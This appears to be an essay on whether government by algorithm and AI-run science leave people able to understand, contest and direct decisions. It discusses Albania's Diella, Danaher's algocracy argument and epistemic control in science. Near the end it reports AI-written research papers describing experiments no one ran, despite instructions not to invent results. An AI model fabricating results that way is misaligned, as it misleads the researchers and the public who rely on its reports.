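# Human Self-Governance and Oversight When AI Does Science and Makes Government Decisions

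## What self-governance means and which decisions machines now make

Governments delegate public decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) when they let software do part or all of the work that officials, judges and legislators used to do, such as assessing a claim, choosing whom to audit or drafting a statute. Public bodies have used computers for routine administration for decades. In recent years they have added large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and a few governments now talk about handing over whole procedures. AI systems also carry out parts of scientific research with little human direction.

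Health cover for older Americans offers a concrete case. Medicare is the US public insurance programme for people over 65, and private insurers run a large part of it, Medicare Advantage. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders describe, in Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, how these insurers use algorithms to review, approve and deny coverage, at times against the recommendation of the patient's own doctor. In 2025 the federal agency in charge of Medicare went further and set up a scheme that pays vendors for using AI to reject requests for "wasteful" treatment quickly. (A reader commenting below the essay noted that the scheme covers six states and a limited set of services, and that a clinician reviews the denials.)

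Suppose an insurer's software refuses a woman's request for a back operation. To contest the refusal, she needs to know the rule and the facts behind it, so that she can argue that the facts are wrong or that the rule does not fit her case. She also needs someone with the power to reverse it. Voters can lose control over coverage policy too, though they are less likely to notice. They can punish a government for its policy only if they can find out what it is, and a threshold inside a vendor's model may settle who gets an operation without any legislator having voted on it. If the agency has also let go the staff who once did this work, a new government may struggle to return to human review, even if it won an election promising to do so. Using AI does not by itself cause these problems. As Schneier and Sanders point out, an agency could use the same technology to approve necessary treatment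 faster.

### Four abilities

Self-governance means that people can help make, understand, contest and change the decisions that bind them. They help make a decision when they have a say in it or in the rule behind it, by voting, through a representative or by putting their own case to an official. They understand a decision when they can learn what the authorities decided and why. They can contest it when they have a practical way to challenge it and get it altered. Together, they can change course by amending the rule, replacing the people in charge or withdrawing the system.

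In *The Threat of Algocracy*, a 2016 philosophy paper, Danaher warns that algorithms could limit people's ability to take part in public decisions and to understand them. Self-governance also requires the ability to contest decisions and change course, because a person can have a say in a decision, understand it and still be stuck with it.

Nobody has all four abilities in full over every decision. Claimants do not write benefit rules, and most voters never read them. They rely on representatives, a caseworker's letter explaining the decision, tribunals, journalists and the next election. The practical test is whether these still work once software is involved. Delegation is in itself compatible with self-governance. Parliaments have always handed work to ministries and agencies, and a people that knowingly hands work to a machine, and can take it back, is still governing itself.

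Self-governance is separate from good outcomes. If a benefits system never made a mistake, but no one could follow its workings or amend its rules, claimants would fare well under it without governing themselves. Voters, by contrast, govern themselves even when they choose a foolish policy, see what it does and repeal it ten years later. Philosophers disagree about how much results and procedures each contribute to legitimacy, which a public decision procedure needs in order to exercise authority over people rightfully. Danaher thinks both count. If only results mattered, he argues, we might have to accept the cruel treatment of a witness because it made the decision more accurate. We might also have to accept a plainly harmful decision because everyone had been able to participate, if procedure were all that mattered.

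Self-governance also differs from personal autonomy, which is a person's control over her own life. A patient who pays for the back operation out of her savings regains some autonomy but has no more say over Medicare's rules than before. A taxpayer who loses a fair appeal has less money to spend as she likes, but she still helps make the tax law through her representatives.

### Where the person stands

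Debates about military drones produced terms for the role of people in automated systems, and Danaher applies them to government, using tax enforcement as an example. Software at a tax office might search returns for signs of evasion. With a human in the loop, the software can flag a return, but an inspector must approve an audit before it begins. With a human on the loop, the software opens audits and sends the letters itself, while an inspector monitors the cases and can stop any of them. With humans out of the loop, the software selects, opens and concludes audits, and no one monitors them or can intervene.

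Danaher defines the terms slightly differently. With a human in the loop, the algorithm selects targets only when an official asks it to. With a human on the loop, it automatically issues recommendations, arrest warrants or court summonses, and officials choose whether to act on them. Under the drone definitions, the second arrangement arguably still has a human in the loop, since nothing happens to the taxpayer until a person acts. Anyone told that a system has "a human in the loop" therefore still needs to know which step the person controls.

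It helps to place the software's contribution on a ladder that runs from advice to execution:

| Rung | What the tax software does | What it leaves to the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Summarises a return and lists unusual entries | Forming a view and deciding |
| Recommendation | Proposes an audit of this taxpayer | Accepting or rejecting the proposal |
| Decision | Settles that the audit will take place | Carrying it out |
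| Execution | Opens the file, sends the notice and holds back the refund | Stopping it, if the office allows that |

The rungs describe what an office's rules permit, which may differ from what its officials do. If an inspector accepts every proposal after ten seconds, the recommendations are in effect decisions. Danaher calls such officials "mere implementers of algorithm-based judgments", and on paper they may look the same as officials who deliberate.

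How much an inspector can check also depends on the kind of software. Rule-based software applies rules that people wrote, such as flagging every return on which deductions exceed 40% of income. The inspector can read that rule, and so can the taxpayer's lawyer if the office discloses it. Machine learning derives patterns from past data, so a flag may reflect a weighting of several hundred factors that no official chose. Following the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, Danaher distinguishes systems whose grounds someone can explain in human language from systems whose factors are too complex for that. A person in or on the loop of the second kind of system may still be in a poor position to second-guess it.

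Agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions, complicates review further. A tax office might instruct such a system to deal with a late return, and the system might then look up bank records, write to the taxpayer, process the reply and set a penalty. The inspector no longer has a single output to approve, and a mistake in an early step can affect all the later ones. The United Arab Emirates has announced a plan to use agentic AI in government.

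### What AI does in government

Most known uses of AI in courts and legislatures give it a small role in the decision. Schneier and Sanders report that a Colombian judge was the first to use AI publicly in making a ruling, in 2023. A year later, the US circuit judge Kevin Newsom began to consult AI for a second opinion on the plain meaning of words in statutes, and in 2025 a District of Columbia appeals court used ChatGPT for a question about what counts as common knowledge. In lawmaking, the first law written entirely by AI was passed in Brazil in 2023, and the French government built a model to help parliament handle amendments. By the end of 2024, according to the same essay, 20% of legislative staff in US states said they used AI and another 40% were considering it. In all these cases a judge or an elected body still made the decision, at least formally, while AI has a larger role in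 Medicare denials.

These examples are mostly firsts, so they give little idea of how common the practice is. Schneier and Sanders suspect they have found only a fraction of the cases in which judges consulted an AI, because a judge may have no duty to disclose it. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) claim more broadly, in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, that AI already helps governments allocate resources and increasingly informs the decisions of courts and bureaucracies, but they give no figures. Schneier and Sanders cautiously conclude that "we are already being governed with AI", though people are not about to be fully governed by it.

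### Albania's AI "minister"

Albania appears to be the exception in having put a machine in its cabinet. Diella (Albanian for "sun") began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced it as minister for public procurement. According to Akin Gump's summary of the announcement, *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella was to assess each bid for a public contract independently and objectively, so that tenders would be "100% free of corruption". That task would have put Diella on or near the decision rung.

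Other official statements described a smaller role for Diella. A week later the government played parliament a recorded video in which the avatar said it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Semini, 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, Associated Press). The Council of Ministers' web page, reproduced in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, describes a mission of making services more accessible, digitising documents and bringing AI into important sectors, and does not mention awarding contracts.

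Diella's documented work is that of a chatbot. The same web page reports 972,000 interactions up to September 2025 and 36,000 documents with Diella's digital stamp. There is no comparable record for procurement. In October 2025 an IT specialist, Besmir Semanaj, called Diella "just a chatbot" in DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The government had by then released no details of its training data, code or human supervision. Almost a year later, the head of the public procurement agency said the project was "still in development" and the agency's staff had only just finished writing the technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026).

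In November 2026 Rama said that the government was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system. The published speech, Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë* (2026), says that Diella will assemble a file on each company from more than 40 public registers and supervise the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids. The agency's summary states that decision-making will remain human. Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him promising that, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", anyone with concerns could check the process by hand. In fourteen months the machine's planned role had shrunk from judging bids to preparing and monitoring the work of the people who judge them.

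A tender system can hardly be more trustworthy than the people who can alter it. Albanian prosecutors accuse officials of AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella itself to do this.

Legally, Diella is not a minister. President Bajram Begaj's decrees of September 2025 made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", and 39 opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to annul those provisions. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reported that the court refused on 8 October 2026. It published its full reasoning a month later. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the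 court held that it could not review the decrees in the abstract because they addressed only the prime minister and laid down no general rule. It also held that the lawmakers had no standing to bring a dispute over powers because they had not shown an infringement of their own powers. Finally, it found that Diella held no cabinet seat and was an AI platform for processing procurement data, without legal personality or the capacity to act independently. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

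The judges nevertheless set conditions for any public use of AI, including a clear legal basis, human and institutional oversight, and a way to suspend a system if its data may have been manipulated. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), accountability always stays with the body or official who holds the legal power. Rama had taken the same position at the United Nations in September, saying that no machine has democratic legitimacy and that a name must stand behind every public decision, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported.

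It is less clear who is responsible for Diella's decisions. Someone responsible for running a system is not obviously responsible for each bid it scores, and ABC Color noted that the government had never made a particular person legally responsible for Diella's decisions. This gap matters little while Diella decides nothing, but it would matter to a company that lost a contract because of its output.

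### Research, and two questions

Scientists have adopted AI without any official decree. AI systems now search the literature, write and run code, analyse data and draft papers, and some research results are largely AI-written. A scientist, like a tax inspector, can be in, on or out of the loop. She risks losing epistemic control, the ability to understand, check and direct the methods that produce her results. This also matters to people outside science, because governments rely on research when they approve medicines or set pollution limits.

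Delegation raises two questions in both government and science. The first is whether it undermines self-governance, or whether people can hand over a great deal of work and still keep the four abilities. The second is whether human oversight repairs any damage, or merely attaches a person's name to a decision they had no real means of judging.

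## Can government by algorithm be legitimate?

Whether delegation undermines self-governance depends partly on what gives a public decision its authority. Critics often call automated decisions illegitimate, but *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) points out that they rarely draw on political philosophers' work on legitimacy. That work includes a well-developed argument against rule by algorithm and several good replies to it.

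### What makes a procedure legitimate

Instrumental accounts of legitimacy judge a procedure only by its results. A public insurer's claims software would be legitimate to the extent that it approves the back operations patients need and refuses the ones they don't, and more legitimate than human caseworkers if it makes fewer mistakes. Procedural accounts start from the difficulty of knowing the right result in advance. People disagree about how much the insurer should spend on back surgery, so proceduralists judge a decision by how it was made, especially by whether the people it affects could understand the process and contribute to it. Mixed accounts require both good results and a good procedure.

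Danaher holds a mixed account, partly because it is hard to say where a procedure ends and its outcome begins. If officials bully a claimant during an interview, her distress could count as a flaw in the procedure or as a bad result of it, and under a mixed account it is objectionable either way. But a mixed account does not by itself settle how much accuracy would make up for a given loss of participation, which is the subject of much of the disagreement about algorithms in government.

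### Estlund's argument about rule by experts

The philosopher David Estlund noticed that people who judge procedures by their results come under pressure to accept epistocracy, or rule by those believed to know best. Danaher sets out the argument in four steps:

1. There are outcomes, independent of any procedure, against which we ought to judge the legitimacy of public decision-making.
2. In any society, some people are better than others at recognising those outcomes.
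3. If there are such people, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when they have sole or predominant authority.
4. Therefore, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when authority is concentrated in a knowledgeable elite.

The first premise implies that a policy on approving medicines can be mistaken even if everyone voted for it. The second is modest, since pharmacologists do know more about medicines than most voters. The third is the contentious one, because it moves from knowing more to having the right to rule.

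Estlund does not accept the conclusion, because he thinks that a government must be able to justify its procedures to the people who live under them with reasons they can understand, and that rule by experts may fail this test. An expert may be right but unable to explain her reasons, or lay people may be unable to follow them. People may also keep deferring to a group long after everyone has forgotten why it deserved their trust.

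Estlund was thinking of a stable class of people with generally superior judgement. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen objected that a group might know better only about certain decisions, or only for a time. This broader idea of epistocracy makes the argument relevant to software. A tax office only has to think that its fraud model picks returns to audit better than its inspectors do to prefer the model's selection, even if it doesn't think the model would be good at other decisions.

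One can also dispute the first premise. Pournaras and colleagues observe that no established science determines which goal a society should optimise for. Software can therefore be "better" only relative to a goal that somebody has chosen. This is a serious problem for putting a machine in charge of government as a whole, but it matters less for narrow tasks, such as finding unpaid tax, where a legislature has already chosen the goal.

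### Danaher's argument

Danaher builds a shorter argument on Estlund's model. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits the scope for both, and so threatens the legitimacy of public decision-making. He calls the resulting system of government algocracy. Officials can remain in their posts while algorithms structure what they see and do, so algocracy doesn't require machines to seize power.

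Danaher separates two concerns about government algorithms, hiddenness and opacity. The hiddenness concern is that agencies collect data about people secretly and without their consent. Many people object on these grounds, and in 2014 the European Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store customer data for up to two years, because it interfered so seriously with privacy. Danaher sets this concern aside and focuses on opacity, which would remain even if the privacy problem were solved. A taxpayer might have agreed to every use of her bank records and know exactly which ones the tax office holds, yet still not know why its model picked her out.

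Danaher illustrates opacity with Amazon's warehouses. Warehouse workers used to store similar things together, so they could find a book among other books. Amazon's "chaotic storage" software puts each item wherever there is room and records its barcode, so very different products sit side by side. This wastes less and moves stock faster. The workers understand the system's purpose, but none of them could find their way around the shelves without it. Danaher fears that public decision-making could become opaque in the same way as governments adopt one useful system after another.

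Danaher thinks taxpayers need to know more than that a tax office's software looks for likely evaders. He argues that because the office exercises coercive power over people who are its officials' moral equals, they must be able to examine and criticise the factors the system relies on. A taxpayer needs to know that large cash deposits count against her, for example, before she can argue that this is unfair to people in trades where customers pay in cash. Danaher does not think she needs to know every detail of the model, but he leaves open how much is enough.

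Governments could in principle use only systems that people can understand, but Danaher sees three obstacles. First, companies keep their software secret to protect their business, and agencies do so to stop people from gaming it. Second, making machine-learning systems easier to interpret can reduce their performance. Third, new programs run on top of older ones, so an output may depend on the interaction of many pieces of code written by different teams.

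Danaher doubts that the real threat could come from the people who design the systems, because they too may lose track of how the systems work. Even if the designers did understand them, citizens would be ruled by an expert elite, which is what Estlund warned about.

The argument's weak point is its first premise. If participation and comprehension are strictly necessary for legitimacy, no gain in accuracy could compensate for their loss. Yet Danaher calls opacity "just one moral mark" against algorithmic systems and wants to weigh it against their benefits. These positions are easier to reconcile if legitimacy comes in degrees, as the philosopher Seth Lazar holds (Lazar, 2022, *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*). An opaque system would then be less legitimate than an otherwise identical comprehensible one, and the government would have to show that the system's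 benefits outweighed the loss of legitimacy.

### Four remedies

Because the benefits are real, Danaher does not recommend dismantling these systems. He considers four ways to keep them while preserving people's ability to take part, and finds none sufficient alone.

The most familiar safeguard is human review. A 1995 European directive already gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz proposed a fuller version, in which people would learn that an algorithm had targeted them, examine the evidence and the logic it applied, and appeal to an impartial adjudicator. Danaher objects that reviewers cannot do much with a system that no one can interpret. Lawmakers could require interpretable systems, but this would sacrifice some of the benefits and meet resistance from companies and agencies,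 especially once opaque systems were established.

Danaher thinks review would run into trouble even if the systems were interpretable. Few citizens or judges could work through the software themselves, so they would depend on specialists they lacked the confidence to challenge, and algocracy would give way to epistocracy, or rule by experts. This worry seems overstated. Courts already rely on pathologists and accountants without handing government over to them, and a claimant can call her own expert. Danaher accepts that ordinary government involves deferring to experts, but he sees this as a compromise to escape if possible, and he expects data-mining to widen the gap between experts and everyone else. Expert-led review is therefore an imperfect remedy, but it could still be much better than no review.

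Danaher had earlier proposed enhancing people's minds with drugs or brain implants that help them process more information and control distorting emotions. In the 2016 paper he finds this proposal inadequate. Enhancement within the normal human range might raise everyone to the level of today's experts and so reduce the threat of epistocracy, but it would not enable anyone to follow a model that combines billions of data points. He sees more promise in pairing enhancement with a law that restricts governments to systems that experts can understand. But the technology may not arrive in time, and governments would have to make it available to everyone and teach people how the systems work.

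Citizens might instead record the authorities, a practice called "sousveillance", or watching from below. Steve Mann, its best-known advocate, argues that someone whom an office treats unfairly could then bring documentary evidence instead of relying on her word. A recording would help a claimant prove that a caseworker had insulted her, but it wouldn't help her understand why a model had refused her claim, because a recording of an official reading out a score doesn't include the reasons for it.

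The last remedy is to give everyone an AI partner to help them make sense of the other systems. Danaher objects that governments and large companies would still have far more data than individuals, and that most people would depend on somebody else to build their partner. He also points to chess, where teams of humans and computers played better than either did alone when he wrote. The best human players did not make the best teammates, because they were too inclined to second-guess the computer. If success requires deference, he argues, AI partners might leave people receiving advice but no longer understanding or shaping what happens to them.

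The comparison with chess is limited, however, because a chess team can win without its human member understanding the moves. A woman appealing against the refusal of an operation may want her AI partner to explain the refusal so that she can decide what to argue. Chatbots have since made such partners widely available. Pournaras and colleagues describe work by one of their contributors, Sharoff, on using AI to simplify official language and to help people turn everyday experience into arguments for public debate. These uses count against Danaher's claim that reliance on algorithms reduces participation, though Sharoff warns that the systems may also introduce bias and false information. For example, an AI partner that misread the refusal letter would leave the woman confident in a false explanation.

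Some philosophers would go further and treat the partner as part of the user's own mind, as a notebook can be part of someone's memory. Danaher replies that legitimate participation requires conscious understanding, which a person does not gain merely by using a tool. For example, someone who gets an answer from a calculator has not followed the calculation. He also considers physically merging people with algorithms, but he regards this as speculative and doubts that the individual citizen whom liberal politics aims to respect would still exist afterward.

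### Does opacity matter in itself?

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that Danaher overstates the importance of opacity. Volkov holds that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of duties owed to the public and of the public's rights. A judge who conceals her reasons, for example, may breach a duty to explain her ruling and deprive the defendant of a fair appeal. But algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that standards designed for human rulers apply less strongly to algorithmic ones, and that anyone who thinks algocracy is illegitimate needs new arguments.

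The first half of this reply is persuasive. Nobody minds that the tax office's mail-sorting software is opaque, because no one has a right to an explanation of it. The second half works only if the algorithm is the ruler. When a tax office uses a model to choose whom to audit, the office still owes taxpayers whatever explanation it owed them before, even if the software itself has no duties. The Albanian Constitutional Court took a similar view of Diella when it held that accountability stays with whoever holds the legal power. Volkov's challenge would be harder to meet if no person or institution were responsible for the system.

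Lazar argues that the powerful have a duty to be able to explain their decisions, which opacity can violate. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same to you. In his view, even officials who use power for good ends must use it in the right way (procedural legitimacy) and have the right to use it (proper authority). Both conditions are part of legitimacy in the broader sense used here. The duty to explain follows because a political community cannot hold its rulers to account if it cannot find out whether they meet these conditions.

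They owe this duty mainly to the community as a whole, according to Lazar, as well as to the person whom a decision affects. This makes it less burdensome than it may sound. An agency need not send everyone a personal explanation of every decision. It must be able to explain its decision-making system, when called on, so that a reasonably competent citizen could judge whether it is using its power properly. Lazar thinks such an explanation should cover:

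- the rules that the system applies, including any changes that designers made to suit the software;
- the data behind it, and whether they are appropriate evidence for the decision;
- whether it treats relevantly similar people alike;
- whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result;
- which people made the choices that led to the outcome, and who authorised them.

This list partly fills the gap Danaher left between a coarse explanation and a complete one. It also answers the complaint that explanations would help people cheat. If a tax office cannot publish the factors that trigger an audit, it can disclose them in confidence to the public's representatives. But an ordinary claimant may still lack the time or training to use an explanation that a competent citizen could in theory understand. This is likely to be especially hard on people with low incomes, who deal with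 benefits systems more than most.

Human decisions are opaque too. An official may not know why she distrusted a claimant, and the reasons in her letter may be ones she thought of afterwards. The objection is that if legitimacy requires real reasons, human government also fails. Lazar answers that explaining a public decision does not require knowing what anyone was thinking. An office can show which procedure it followed, what evidence it used, what rationale it gave and whether the official had authority to decide. But defenders of algorithms can use this answer too, because if institutional explanations are enough for officials, they should be enough for software, and Lazar thinks such explanations are technically feasible.

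### Accuracy, consistency and bias

The strongest argument for algorithmic government is that it would often serve people better. Tax agencies are short of staff, and their inspectors may miss connections between different sets of financial records. Software can search all the records. Danaher accepts that algorithms have already outperformed human experts at prediction in certain fields. An agency that refuses to use a more accurate system therefore has to justify the extra mistakes, including to the honest taxpayers it audits needlessly.

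Some of the benefits are procedural. Fairness requires treating like cases alike, and a fixed program applies the same rule every time. Tal Zarsky adds that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious prejudice. He also suggests that some of the unease about algorithms comes from a privileged majority that expects human discretion to work in its favour. Danaher does not endorse this argument, because designers can build their own biases into a system. But he thinks careful designers could reduce bias, making some algorithmic procedures fairer than the human ones they replaced.

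However, applying a rule consistently helps only if the rule is a good one. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people notices demanding repayment of benefits. Lazar reports that the system averaged people's incomes when it should not have, and that its errors fell disproportionately on those least able to afford them. A single official making the same mistake could have harmed only the people on her own caseload. Lazar makes a similar point about COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to inform decisions about detaining defendants before trial. The company's chief executive could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling its engineers to adopt one definition of fairness rather than another.

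People who defend algorithms for their accuracy often compare them with medicines. Most patients would choose a treatment no one understands over a less effective one that doctors could explain. Lazar replies that patients have three reasons for confidence that people subject to government often lack. Researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients have grounds for trusting their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. Government systems can be hard to test this way because their decisions may change the outcomes they are supposed to predict. If a court detains a defendant on a model's recommendation, nobody finds out whether he would have offended if released.

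This reply limits the case for accuracy but does not defeat it, because an agency can sometimes run a proper test. It could audit a random sample of returns, including ones the model had passed as honest, and compare the model's results with those of its inspectors. If the model proves clearly better, its opacity is easier to tolerate.

### Can voters authorise a system they do not understand?

On one view, a democratic decision to use an algorithm could make it legitimate even if its individual outputs remained hard to explain. Voters already authorise most of what their governments do without understanding it. A parliament might debate a benefits algorithm in public, explain why it wanted one, pass a law to introduce it and leave appeals to people who must give reasons for their decisions. Voters who disliked the results could elect a parliament that would repeal the law.

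Lazar also starts from the view that people have the right to exercise power over others who have authorised them, typically through democratic processes. But he compares authorisation to consent, which carries little weight if the person giving it does not know what she is agreeing to. It must also be public, so that everyone can tell whether it still holds and can withdraw it if necessary.

To show why publicity matters, Lazar imagines a town that lets a computer choose a thousand residents at random to enforce its litter laws. The computer notifies them in secret and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up litter that you did not drop, and she cannot prove that she is one of the thousand. He argues that the town tried to give her authority and failed. A caseworker is in a similar position if they cannot show that anyone authorised the vendor's threshold for refusing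 an operation.

Even informed, public authorisation may not be enough for self-governance. Lazar describes a person who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do very well. She chose her astrologer and can dismiss him at any time, yet she seems less in control of her life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. In the same way, a community that relies on a model it cannot understand governs itself less fully than it could, even if it voted for the model. The loss is partial, and a community might reasonably accept it in exchange for better hospitals, but it should at least know enough about the system's effects to judge whether the exchange is still worthwhile.

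### Objections that do not depend on opacity

Some critics would object to rule by algorithm even if everyone could see how it worked. One objection is that a prediction about one person can rest on what other people did. A model may flag a builder because people with similar accounts have evaded tax in the past. Even if the tax office told her this openly, it would not be citing anything she had done. That may be reason enough to audit her, since an audit can clear her, but it is a poor reason to fine her, because a public penalty should connect the law with the facts of her own case. Officials make the same mistake when they profile people by occupation or neighbourhood, so leaving decisions to humans does not guarantee that it will be avoided.

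A more far-reaching objection draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought that politics exists where people meet as equals to speak and act together. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (Herzog, 2021) takes three ideas from her. Plurality means that people encounter each other as distinct individuals, not as examples of a type. Natality is the human power to begin something new. Judgment means assessing a particular case by imagining how it looks to other people, rather than simply applying a rule. Herzog argues that algorithmic decision-making conflicts with all three because it sorts people into categories, projects patterns from past data into the future, and works towards goals that someone else has set.

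Officials in a welfare office might meet each day to share out work and discuss difficult cases. If the office replaces the meeting with software that assigns the cases, the work may go faster, but the officials lose a chance to notice that the welfare programme is pursuing the wrong aim. Herzog gives the example of drug addiction treatment, where people stopped seeing addiction as purely medical and began to consider its social causes. She argues that this shift took human action and political struggle, which no software could have started. She also expects the losses to be unequal, because executives will keep their meetings while junior staff and people who depend on public services lose theirs.

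Herzog intends her argument to hold even if designers solved the problems of bias and unfairness, but parts of it are now dated. She says that algorithms work only within a single domain and that there is no sense in trying to persuade one. Today's language models discuss almost any subject, respond to objections and can suggest aims that their users had not considered. Her argument now has to rest on the value of people working out their common affairs together, which a machine does not replace, however clever it is. She hints at this when she asks what the point would be of having algorithms write poems.

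Her conclusion also has limits. She welcomes algorithms for repetitive tasks with settled goals and clear criteria of success, and hopes they could free up time for politics. She treats her argument as one consideration among several, which an emergency might outweigh. She also doesn't claim that existing offices are full of equal and open discussion. Software displaces little judgment where a caseworker only checks a claimant's age against a threshold.

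The remaining objection is that citizens would live under a power they cannot control. Lazar observes that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, simply because he is a dictator. His subjects depend on his goodwill and cannot make him continue it. In a democracy, citizens can limit officials' power, challenge its use and replace the officials. An algorithm that nobody could amend or remove would put even well-treated citizens in the same position as the dictator's subjects.

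Officials can also check each other's power. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) describes government institutions as places where people with different views and incentives clash, and argues that a liberal state depends on this internal resistance. If a president ordered tax inspectors to harass his opponents, some inspectors might refuse, delay or tell a journalist. Software that selected taxpayers for audit would follow its new instructions. *Erasing Agonism* (2026) argues that algorithmic government suppresses contestation even more than Leviathan, the all-powerful sovereign imagined by Thomas Hobbes. But inspectors can also obstruct a lawful reform that voters chose, and software would remove that obstacle too.

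### A perfectly explainable and accurate system

If a benefits system never made a mistake in applying the law and could explain each decision in terms any competent citizen would understand, Danaher's complaint about comprehension would not apply to it, and it would meet Lazar's demand for explanation. Volkov suggests that worries about opacity depend on the rights it leads governments to violate, and those worries would not apply either. The system would also do better than human officials, who make mistakes and sometimes invent their reasons.

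Danaher's requirement of participation would still apply, because a claimant can understand a rule without having had a say in it. But parliament could meet the requirement by debating the rule, consulting claimants and inviting them to propose changes, and the software need not prevent this. The objection to judging people by their resemblance to others would also still apply if the system used that resemblance to make predictions, but not if it only compared a claimant's documented income with the limit in the statute.

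The Arendtian objection exposes a problem with the thought experiment itself. "Accurate" has a clear meaning when the law defines who qualifies for a benefit, but not when people disagree about what the benefit is for, or about whether society should help the unemployed with money, training or public jobs. Even a system that could forecast the effects of each policy very precisely would have no correct answer to report. Herzog's argument is strongest for these decisions, and the instrumental case for an algorithm is weakest, because nobody can show that the algorithm would decide better than people.

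A government can answer the objection about control by ensuring that people can challenge the system's decisions, change its rules and replace it, as it does for officials. Perfect accuracy and explanation would not answer the objection. They could even make things worse if a government used the system to carry out an unjust law, because no clerk would be there to hesitate. People who kept the power to challenge, change and replace the system could legitimately use it to apply rules they had debated and adopted, even if no official approved each payment.

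The ability to replace the system has to be practical as well as legal, so the benefits office would need to keep enough staff and records to pay claimants without it.

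## Does AI-run science still leave people understanding and direction?

Even rules that people have debated and adopted rest on facts that most of them cannot check. For example, whether an insurer should pay for a back operation depends partly on whether surgery works better than physiotherapy. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) argues that people cannot contest or correct what they do not understand. If nobody could say why a pollution limit should be 10 units rather than 20, voters could argue about little except whether to trust the source.

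Research also affects which policies people can choose from. The insurer cannot sensibly cover an exercise programme that nobody has tested. If researchers have spent twenty years studying only drugs and surgery, holding an election will not produce the missing evidence. Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University writes in Newsday that science also helps to settle social conflicts, and he fears that autonomous AI would weaken this role.

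### Three possible losses

As AI takes over more research, people could stop understanding the results, controlling the methods or setting the research agenda. Any one of these can happen without the others.

The physicist Mario Krenn and two colleagues used AI to search for better gravitational-wave detectors, which hundreds of researchers had spent decades refining. It found more than a dozen designs that should in theory be more sensitive. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, report that physicists can compute these designs by hand, but that half a year of analysis did not reveal why they work. The physicists had chosen the problem and could check the answer without relying on the program that found it, so they kept direction and a good deal of control even though they lacked understanding.

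The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks define what was missing fairly exactly. They say scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. An engineer who understands bridges, for example, can see that a longer span will sag more before she works out by how much. Krenn's group has met this standard with other machine designs. It worked out the principle behind a new way of entangling photons that a program had found, and later wrote an algorithm, Theseus, that presents its solutions as simplified graphs so that physicists can understand and reuse the ideas. Scientists can therefore sometimes understand what a machine discovers, although this usually takes weeks and may fail.

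Scientists can also lose control of methods even when the results are easy to understand. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes AI-written papers that reported supplementary experiments no one had run, even though the system had been told not to invent results. A reader could understand such a paper fully and still be wrong about where its conclusions came from.

Direction is the power to decide which questions researchers pursue and what the answers mean for human purposes. A health ministry could understand every finding and verify every method, yet still lose this power if its grant panel always funded the topics that an AI system ranked highest.

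### Can scientists control methods they cannot follow?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that computational science pushes people away from the centre of the search for knowledge. Earlier instruments had taken over some of the work of the senses, but he thought computers would displace people more radically. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

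1. A machine-learning system constructs its own internal representations of what it studies. People design the hardware and the architecture but not these details.
2. Scientists stay in control as long as they can translate the relevant parts of the system's work into the concepts of their own field.
3. Some systems are opaque in a way that prevents this translation, because human beings are unable to know everything relevant about how they work.
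4. Scientists who rely on such systems therefore cannot evaluate them on their own terms.

The opacity comes partly from how deep neural networks store information. In a traditional scientific model, most variables stand for something a scientist can name, such as temperature or pressure. In a deep network, many nodes together represent a single feature, and each node helps to represent many features. Humphreys thought that some of these features might be real aspects of nature that people cannot interpret.

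Ratti defines control more precisely using two conditions adapted from work on autonomous weapons. The tracking condition requires a method to respond to the standards that scientists in the field accept. The tracing condition requires that at least one scientist can follow how the method reached its outcome. A method can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. The polymerase chain reaction, a routine technique for copying DNA, meets both well, since biologists have benchmarks for each step and can explain how the final product was made. A neural network that classifies scans as cancerous or healthy may meet them much less well. It can score highly by using non-medical information accidentally left in the images, and scientists may find this hard to anticipate.

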